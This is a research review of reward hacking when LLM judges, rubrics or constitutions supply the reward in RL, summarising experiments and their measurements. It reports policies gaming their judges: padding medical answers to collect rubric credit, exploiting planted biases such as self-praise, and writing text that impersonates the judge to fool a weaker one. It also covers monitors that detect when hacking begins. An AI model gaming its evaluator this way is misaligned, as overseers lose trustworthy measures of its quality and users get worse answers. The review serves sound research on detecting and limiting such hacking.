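The gap between a judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it depends heavily on the setting. When the policies reasoned in writing and got most problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

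Hacking isn't inevitable over a short run either. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their calibrated judge against an answer key while using it to train a small Qwen3 policy. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge did not over-reward the policy on average. Each run covered 25,600 responses, whereas the late surge in Liu and colleagues' experiment began only after the judge had graded at least 700,000.

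### More accurate judges that trained weaker policies

In Raychev and colleagues' work on creative writing, the gold judge was the 32-billion-parameter model fitted to Reddit votes, which answers without reasoning. It relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. Answer-Only judges learned to reproduce the verdict. Thinking judges trained by GRPO and were rewarded when their final verdict was correct, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. A bonus for being right in both orders had essentially no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group and GRPO's division by the standard deviation undid the doubling. At every size, the Thinking judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories.

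The judges then trained policies by online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step the policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts don't cancel out, the pair enters the loss

−log σ( β·Δ )

Here Δ measures how much more the policy favours the preferred story over the rejected one than a frozen reference policy does. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories, then used the gold judge's comparisons between samples to give each sample an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%.

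| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only's lead in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained against Answer-Only judges beat those trained against Thinking judges in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. By the end of the run, policies trained against Answer-Only judges had fallen an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for those trained against Thinking judges. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each curve comes from a single training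 run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

A further experiment tested whether training the judge helps at all, by comparing trained judges with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to compare stories. The policy also had 4 billion parameters, and the Elo ratings are on a separate scale. With Answer-Only judges, training helped throughout, and the policy peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the prompted one. With the trained Thinking judge, the policy peaked at 803 around step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460. Meanwhile, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. At step 460, the policy trained against the prompted Thinking judge was slightly ahead, at 542.

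That final lead is weak evidence that fitting a judge to preference labels creates weaknesses for a policy to exploit, because ten steps earlier the trained judge's policy led by 577 to 414. The comparison is also a poor test of a constitution, because the prompt contained no principles of good writing, only the question of which reply better fulfilled the instruction.

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The benefit was less consistent for Thinking judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Larger policies peaked sooner against a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses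 sooner, but they didn't test this.

The experiments may have stopped before the Answer-Only judges' weaknesses appeared. The four best Answer-Only runs all peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or near the end of recorded training. In another set of runs, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 let the policy move further from the reference, and peak gold Elo rose from 357 to 1,122. Stronger optimization was still improving the gold rating, so these results don't show when an Answer-Only judge fails.

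The gold rating also missed at least one obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only snapshot began with the same line. The gold judge compares stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't detect openings repeated across prompts. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3-235B, to compare the two methods' best outputs, it preferred Answer-Only in 42 of 80 cases (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges). The result in seven of eight settings therefore depends heavily on the gold judge, which is itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model and produced the labels used to train the judges under comparison.

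### Accuracy on a fixed test and value as a reward

In both studies, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test poorly predicted how well the judge would train a policy. Ordering the judges from Liu and colleagues' study by agreement shows this most clearly.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Ends in a fall |
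| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Keeps rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Ends in a fall |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Ends in a fall |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Ends in a fall |

The judge with rubrics agreed best with the gold judge, but policies still hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point, yet their policies scored very differently under the gold judge. In Raychev and colleagues' study, even between two versions of the same Thinking judge, the less accurate one trained the better policy. The version from step 250 of training judged 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.3% for the version from step 300.

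They offer a short derivation that helps explain this. If the judge labels a pair correctly, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), and if it reverses the label, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). Subtracting one gradient from the other shows that the mistake changes the policy's update by

β·∇Δ

The damage therefore depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time. The first judge's mistakes are unrelated, so they push the policy in different directions and largely cancel. The second judge's mistakes all favour refusals, so they add up and the policy learns to refuse. Both judges would get the same score on an accuracy test. Such a test also uses a fixed set of responses, whereas the pairs in training come from a policy that keeps changing. Raychev and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, since they lacked the data to check it in their own runs.

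*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on its fixed test strongly predicted how well a reward model would select responses in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it was also important whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. It makes sense that a fixed test is more useful for best-of-n, because the policy generating the responses doesn't change.

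### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies disagree partly because judges trained in different ways share a name. Raychev and colleagues' Thinking judges learned only from whether their verdicts were right. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the gold scores alone, without distillation, and policies hacked them much as they hacked non-reasoning judges. The two studies therefore largely agree about reasoning judges trained only on verdicts or scores.

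*RightDiff* (2026) suggests how such judges go wrong. It compared judges trained only on which response won with judges also rewarded for citing the right differences between the responses. Over 200 training steps, both groups judged about equally well, but the first group's reasons matched the real differences less and less. The paper concludes that these judges were guessing from surface cues. Written reasoning from such a judge offers little protection against a policy that learns to produce those cues.

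The choice of gold judge may explain much of the rest. In each study, the judges that did better worked the same way as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned at length, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered immediately, and so did the judges that usually won. A judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably picks up its weaknesses, so exploits that work on the imitation also raise the gold score.

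Liu and colleagues' results on the length of reasoning fit this explanation but don't prove it. They distilled the gold judge at three levels of effort, and the resulting judges wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Policies hacked the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and gold reward rose highest when they trained against the judge with the longest. Longer reasoning may simply make a better judge, but it also gives the smaller judge more of the gold judge's reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues similarly worry that, on unfamiliar stories, their trained judges may fall back on preferences they share with the gold judge. Human ratings of a few hundred responses from each study would help distinguish better judging from shared weaknesses.

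The non-reasoning judges still differed, failing badly in Liu and colleagues' study and mostly holding up in Raychev and colleagues'. The amount of search may explain some of this, since Raychev and colleagues' policies had about 177,000 stories judged in a typical run, while Liu and colleagues' longest runs involved at least 1.2 million responses. The tasks also differ. General requests often have wrong answers that a strong gold judge can recognise, whereas a gold judge fitted to votes on stories may have no firm basis for marking down a formulaic one. The pairwise comparisons used in creative writing don't seem to be the reason, because Liu and colleagues also tested a non-reasoning pairwise judge, and it led to severe hacking.

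### The nearest arm to a trained reward model

Neither study trained a policy against a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The closest they came was Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning scoring judge. Like a trained reward model, it learns from labels and scores one response at a time. Each score is a probability-weighted average, the same kind that Kwok and colleagues used. The judge also failed in much the same way as Gao and colleagues' reward models. But it learned from absolute scores instead of comparisons, its scores can't exceed 9, and its prompt contained written rules.

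Raychev and colleagues' Answer-Only judges are closer to trained reward models in their training loss, which has the Bradley–Terry form. However, they take both stories as input together, so neither story gets its own score.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) found that judges trained to reason before choosing were about as accurate as Bradley–Terry models on familiar data and much more accurate on unfamiliar data. Models only prompted to judge did worse than Bradley–Terry models on familiar data. The trained judges' advantage could matter once a policy starts producing outputs unlike the judge's training data, but all of these comparisons used fixed tests rather than a policy being optimized against the judge.

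Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing a judge that reads principles without being trained on preference labels. They used an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge, with the general rules in its prompt. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. Training policies against the non-reasoning judge, which was trained from the same model, ended in severe hacking. The untrained judge avoided that outcome but did little to improve the policies. It also reasoned before scoring, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the lack of training on labels.

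## Reinforcement learning against rubrics: errors of the judge and gaps in the text

Liu and colleagues' judges read rubrics but gave one overall score, so researchers could not trace a misleadingly high score to any criterion. When a judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, researchers can check the verdicts to see whether the judge credited a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or whether the response meets the criteria and is still worse than before.

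Suppose a medical rubric includes the criterion "names two warning signs and tells the patient to go to hospital if they appear". If a response names only one sign and still gets the point, the judge has made an error. Another response might name both signs and also recommend a dangerous dose. It earns the point fairly, and if no criterion covers doses, it loses nothing for the mistake. Let J be the judge's score, R* the score from a reader who applied every criterion correctly, and Q the true quality on the same scale. Then

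J − Q = (J − R*) + (R* − Q)

The first difference is judge error, and the second comes from what the rubric omits or weights badly. A better judge reduces only the first. A trained reward model has no written standard, so it has no R* and researchers can't split its errors in this way.

### The reward and the reference panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both failures. Each of their prompts had its own automatically generated rubric. The reward extends the weighted share of satisfied criteria to criteria that describe faults, which have negative weights. With wₖ for the weight of criterion k, and gₖ equal to 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not, it is

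( Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights ) / Σ |wₖ|

When a rubric lists a fault, a response earns that item's weight if the judge doesn't find the fault. But every weight in the training data was positive, so in practice the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

The four main runs each trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for five passes over 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts. They differed only in subject and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study. A medical run involved about a million graded responses, close to the number in that study's longest runs.

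For evaluation, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

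(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Approval from a single panel member is enough to clear a credit, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

### A weak judge and a strong one

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
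| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The policy had overoptimized against a judge that was prompted with explicit criteria and had not been trained as a reward model. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

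The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding more errors to exploit. Suppose that, between two checks, the policy gains 6 points of weight fairly and 4 wrongly, for an exploitation rate of 40%. If it later gains only 2 points fairly but still gains 4 wrongly, the rate becomes 67%. The gap between the two reward curves is better evidence that wrong credit was accumulating.

Ordinary misreading by the strong judge would produce about the rate observed, even though the judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time. Before training, it wrongly credited 4.8% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected another 3.2%. The starting policy satisfied about 29% of the rubric weight, so the judge would have credited roughly 31%, and about 16% of that credit would have been wrong. The policy apparently didn't learn to exploit this judge's errors. Some of the credits the panel rejected may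 also have been correct. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

The same difference between the judges appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the responses using rubrics written by physicians.

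| Training step | Panel reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper puts the loss at 25%, but its listed scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score peaked at step 350 and barely fell afterwards. The weak judge's decline was much milder than the collapses Liu and colleagues saw, and each curve comes from a single training run. Still, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar failure in separate GRPO runs on medical and science rubrics, where scores from a stronger gold judge showed that policies had learned to satisfy the training judge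 without writing better responses.

### How the judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. They used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge was wrong in each case, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions into types.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, for example by inferring a claim from context.
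- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related concept, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The first type counts against the view that clearer instructions prevent exploitation. Both judges already had instructions in the grading prompt to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the errors reflect a general limitation of checking rubrics. The mixes could also be similar because both judges applied the same kinds of criteria. The stable mix suggests that the policy mostly produced more of the near-misses that a judge already misread. That is a less dramatic failure than the deceptive responses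 in Liu and colleagues' study, although a classification of judges' mistakes could miss some forms of deception.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how likely the policy was to write each one with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average, per token, of

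log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because these responses are more likely when the policy is given the rubric. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier. The developer could instead use the gap to choose a stopping point without running a panel.

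The policy also learned to satisfy little of the rubric unaided. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy earned a panel reward of 0.75. Without the rubric, the policy trained against the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The untrained policy could meet most of the criteria when told what they were, but training had to teach it to anticipate them when it couldn't see them.

A narrowing gap shows only that the policy is writing more as it would if it were given the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep narrowing while the responses get worse, as happened in the medical run with the strong judge.

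### Higher rubric scores and worse responses

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy from that run with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The same models made both judgments, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

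| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without rubrics | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

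Those weights gave the policy little incentive to avoid faults. The improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points to the reward (0.902 × 14.9), while the decline on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2. Failing every absence criterion would have subtracted only about 4.4 points, leaving a net gain of 9 points.

An average rubric had about 26 criteria, all hidden from the policy, so mentioning as many relevant things as possible was a sensible way to score. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria they satisfied rose from 26% to 60%. This weakens the argument that separate criteria limit the gain from any one trait, because a longer response can score on a dozen criteria at once.

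Factual correctness scores may have fallen because responses made more claims, rather than because the policy became less accurate per claim. Responses that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The rating scale counts errors, so a longer response with the same error rate gets a lower mark. Patients would still be reading more false statements.

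The "rubric-free" judges also followed written instructions. Their prompt included definitions of the five qualities in the table, along with instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions made the judges more likely to prefer the original model. The experiment therefore compares a detailed checklist for each prompt with a short general standard for all prompts, and the general standard penalized faults that the checklists mostly left out.

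The size of the loss also varied. By GPT-5.4's ratings, training against the strong judge lowered overall quality by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 for the weak judge. On HealthBench's prompts, the three judges rated the policy trained against the strong judge only 0.24 points below the original. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges weren't shown them, so the smaller loss in quality must have another cause, perhaps the prompts.

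Nobody has yet tested the explanation by changing the weights and training again, so the link between presence criteria and worse responses remains a correlation. Other researchers have changed the criteria themselves. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of them at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training.

The strong-judge medical run had looked successful on both the panel's rubric score and HealthBench. A developer who evaluated a rubric-trained policy only with rubrics could therefore miss the problem.

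### Adding a known bias to a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer judge errors from a panel that may share some of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding an error of their own. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response against a rubric, and a second copy checked for an irrelevant feature. The policy received

clean score + α·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. That is a large bonus, since Wang and colleagues counted any clean score above 0.5 as success at the task. They tested four features: particular words, a particular format, blessings, and praise for the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine.

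In the six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the point where two measures had both crossed set thresholds: the gap between the total and clean scores, and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting point.

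The start varied from step 68 to step 478, depending on whether the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. An odds ratio over the first 60 steps measured this tendency. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
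| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

On both datasets, the policy found a feature sooner when that feature was correlated with good work. This is probably because training on the clean score already makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the most exploitable biases would be hard to spot because they look like improvement at first. Detail in medical answers may be a feature of this kind.

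Once hacking began, its growth seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias spread most slowly. Changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 made little difference to that speed. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

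Hacking also lowered scores on separate tests. The starting policy scored 31.7 on IFBench, which measures instruction following, and training without a bonus raised that to 33.3. The three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On Arena-Hard, though, the policy trained to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, ahead of the unbiased run's 8.5.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find the start of hacking from training logs. It could read the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the bonus. Its best version compared early and late responses and located the start of hacking in all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

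The clean score also came from a language-model judge, so any bias that judge already had stayed hidden. More importantly for the comparison with trained reward models, the bonus did not depend on the rubric's wording. A policy could probably discover the same bonus in the same way if researchers added it to a trained reward model's score. The study explains how policies find errors in a reward, but it can't show whether rubric-based rewards or trained reward models have fewer errors.

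### From rubrics to constitutions

These experiments used checklists for particular prompts, whereas a constitution has to apply to every prompt. Shan and Shao interpret exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one of the many sets of criteria that a constitution allows. On this view, a general text should have fewer gaps than any one checklist. A principle such as "be accurate and don't pad" covers false doses and needless disclaimers without naming either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judges with the general standard did penalize such faults.

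But those judges only evaluated finished policies, which had not trained against the judges' standard or had a chance to find its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' judges had a general standard in their prompts, and policies still exploited them.

The judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found probably carry over to constitutions, and may be worse there because the principles are broader. A judge that gives credit for the right topic when the rubric requires a specific claim will have even more freedom when the text requires something like "genuine care". The errors would also be harder to count, because models often disagree about broad principles. Moving from a rubric to a constitution therefore seems to remove some gaps in the text but increase dependence on the judge's reading. No experiment has measured whether this change delays overoptimization.

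### Training with a judge that reads a constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b against a judge that read a whole constitution. The constitution required the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. With the last two rules, the researchers could easily check whether the model had learned the text. The constitution had three versions, which differed in whether and how they justified the rules.

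The model first trained on synthetic documents about the constitution and on example answers that followed it. It then trained for 60 steps with GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge read the constitution and the model's final answer, but not its reasoning. It marked each rule as followed, violated or not applicable, and decided whether the answer was helpful. The reward was 1 if the answer was helpful and violated no rule, and 0 otherwise. Answers to mathematics and coding problems also had to be correct.

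This reward is almost the reverse of the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It pays for avoiding violations, and adding more material can't raise a score that is already 1. An exploit can therefore only tie with an honest answer that passes, although it can still beat an honest answer that fails. The reward also puts less pressure on the policy as answers improve. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both passes and failures is

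1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At a pass rate of 95%, 56% of groups provide a signal, but at 99% only 15% do. A flat quality curve under a judge that passes nearly every response could therefore mean that the search had nearly stopped, as with tied scores in best-of-n sampling.

Khursheed and colleagues measured behaviour before and after the stages of training. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. On harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, the original model gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time and the trained models at most 1.4%. But in a test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three trained versions did worse, at 9.6% and 6.5%, compared with 2.4% for the original. The rate of lying under pressure fell during the first two stages, then returned close to its original level after training against the judge.

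Overoptimization is one possible explanation for that last result, since the constitution required honesty and lying increased while the judge was supplying the reward. But ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks later raised the lying rate as well, from about 18% to between 23% and 25%, so the increase may not come from the judge. The honesty test also put the model under pressure that its training questions may not have included. Chance could also explain the increase, because this training was run only once for each constitution.

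These misbehaviour rates do not form an overoptimization curve, because the study reports them at only a few stages and its tests sometimes apply a different standard from the training judge's. After training, for example, one test of subtle misalignment flagged 40.5% of answers from one version, largely because the test's judge objected to political statements favouring America, which the constitution had asked for.

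The researchers also used another reward to train the models to break their rules by answering harmful requests posed as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model, and by step 120 the two were about level. When the constitution judge graded some of the other prompts during this training, the rate of harmful answers at step 120 was 65%. In a separate experiment with coding tasks that the model could cheat on, adding constitution questions didn't reduce cheating on similar tasks. These experiments show how far good behaviour on some prompts carries over when the model is rewarded for the opposite on others. They don't test whether a policy can fool the constitution judge.

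The amount of search was also small. Sixty steps, each with 58 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, produced about 56,000 graded answers, compared with a million in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. To obtain a curve, researchers could save the policy every few steps, have an independent panel grade its answers against the same constitution, and keep training until the judge's and panel's pass rates diverged or the reward stopped giving a signal.

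## Whether the judge's capability matters more than the form of its instructions

When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a strong one, exploitation stopped growing during training, although both judges read the same rubrics and instructions. Gao and colleagues had found that larger trained reward models also withstand more optimization. Both results suggest a third view, that how well an evaluator withstands optimization depends mainly on its capability and only a little on whether its standard is written down or learned from labels.

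The view that capability matters more can refer to the judge's own ability or to its lead over the policy. If only its own ability matters, a good judge stays good as policies improve, but if its lead matters, any judge becomes unsafe once policies catch up with it.

### Eight judges and two small policies

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tried to separate the two versions. Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward came from one of eight frozen judges, which saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. Wang asked every judge the same one-line question, whether the solution's final answer was correct, and based the reward on its relative preference for "Yes" over "No". Wang ran each of 12 policy and judge combinations two to four times, for 150 to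 250 steps per run.

He measured the depth of hacking by a "fooled fraction". If F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training, and F is the share it accepts later, the fooled fraction is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

This measure is 0 if the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, which gives 0.37.

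| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | – | – |
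| Qwen3, 0.6B | – | – | 0.702 | 0.98 |

*AUC is the chance that, before training, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is for steps 101 to 150.*

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, policies fooled the larger judge less, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC doesn't fully explain the differences either, since the larger Llama and OLMo judges differed by only 0.013 in AUC but by 0.18 in the fooled fraction.

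The policies became more convincing without becoming more accurate. In all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance, judges accepted a growing share of held-out answers, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, roughly one standard error. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted errors were ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that set up the problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

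To check whether the training recipe could improve these policies at all, Wang repeated it with the correct answer as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge caused its earlier flat accuracy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain, so the judges may not have caused its flat accuracy.

To test the relative version, Wang defined the capability gap as

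logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

In two pairs of combinations, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner, although a larger lead should help a judge hold out longer. The pairs were chosen before any experiment with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and in each the weaker judge had the larger lead. In the first pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge led the smaller policy by 2.40, and the 7-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by 1.49. The fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps for the 3-billion-parameter judge and about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the second pair, it reached one half after about 19 steps for the weaker judge and about 37 for the stronger one.

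These pairs are strong evidence that the gap alone doesn't determine the pace when the judge is at least as large as the policy, but they don't show that the gap is irrelevant. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a logit scale plus one of two constants, so the gap and AUC are almost the same variable. The fooled fraction correlated less with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

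The study also doesn't show whether capability matters more than the form of the instructions, because the instructions never varied and no judge read a constitution. It does show how much the judge can matter when the instructions stay the same.

### A judge weaker than its policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) states that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The policy was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, soon overtook the judge, and peaked at 73%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions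 contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

This is a clear case of a policy hacking a weaker judge, and it includes the rise and fall in quality that Wang's runs lacked. But every experiment started from the same policy, and none used a stronger judge for comparison. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it sooner. That change reduced both the judge's absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so both versions of the view predict the result.

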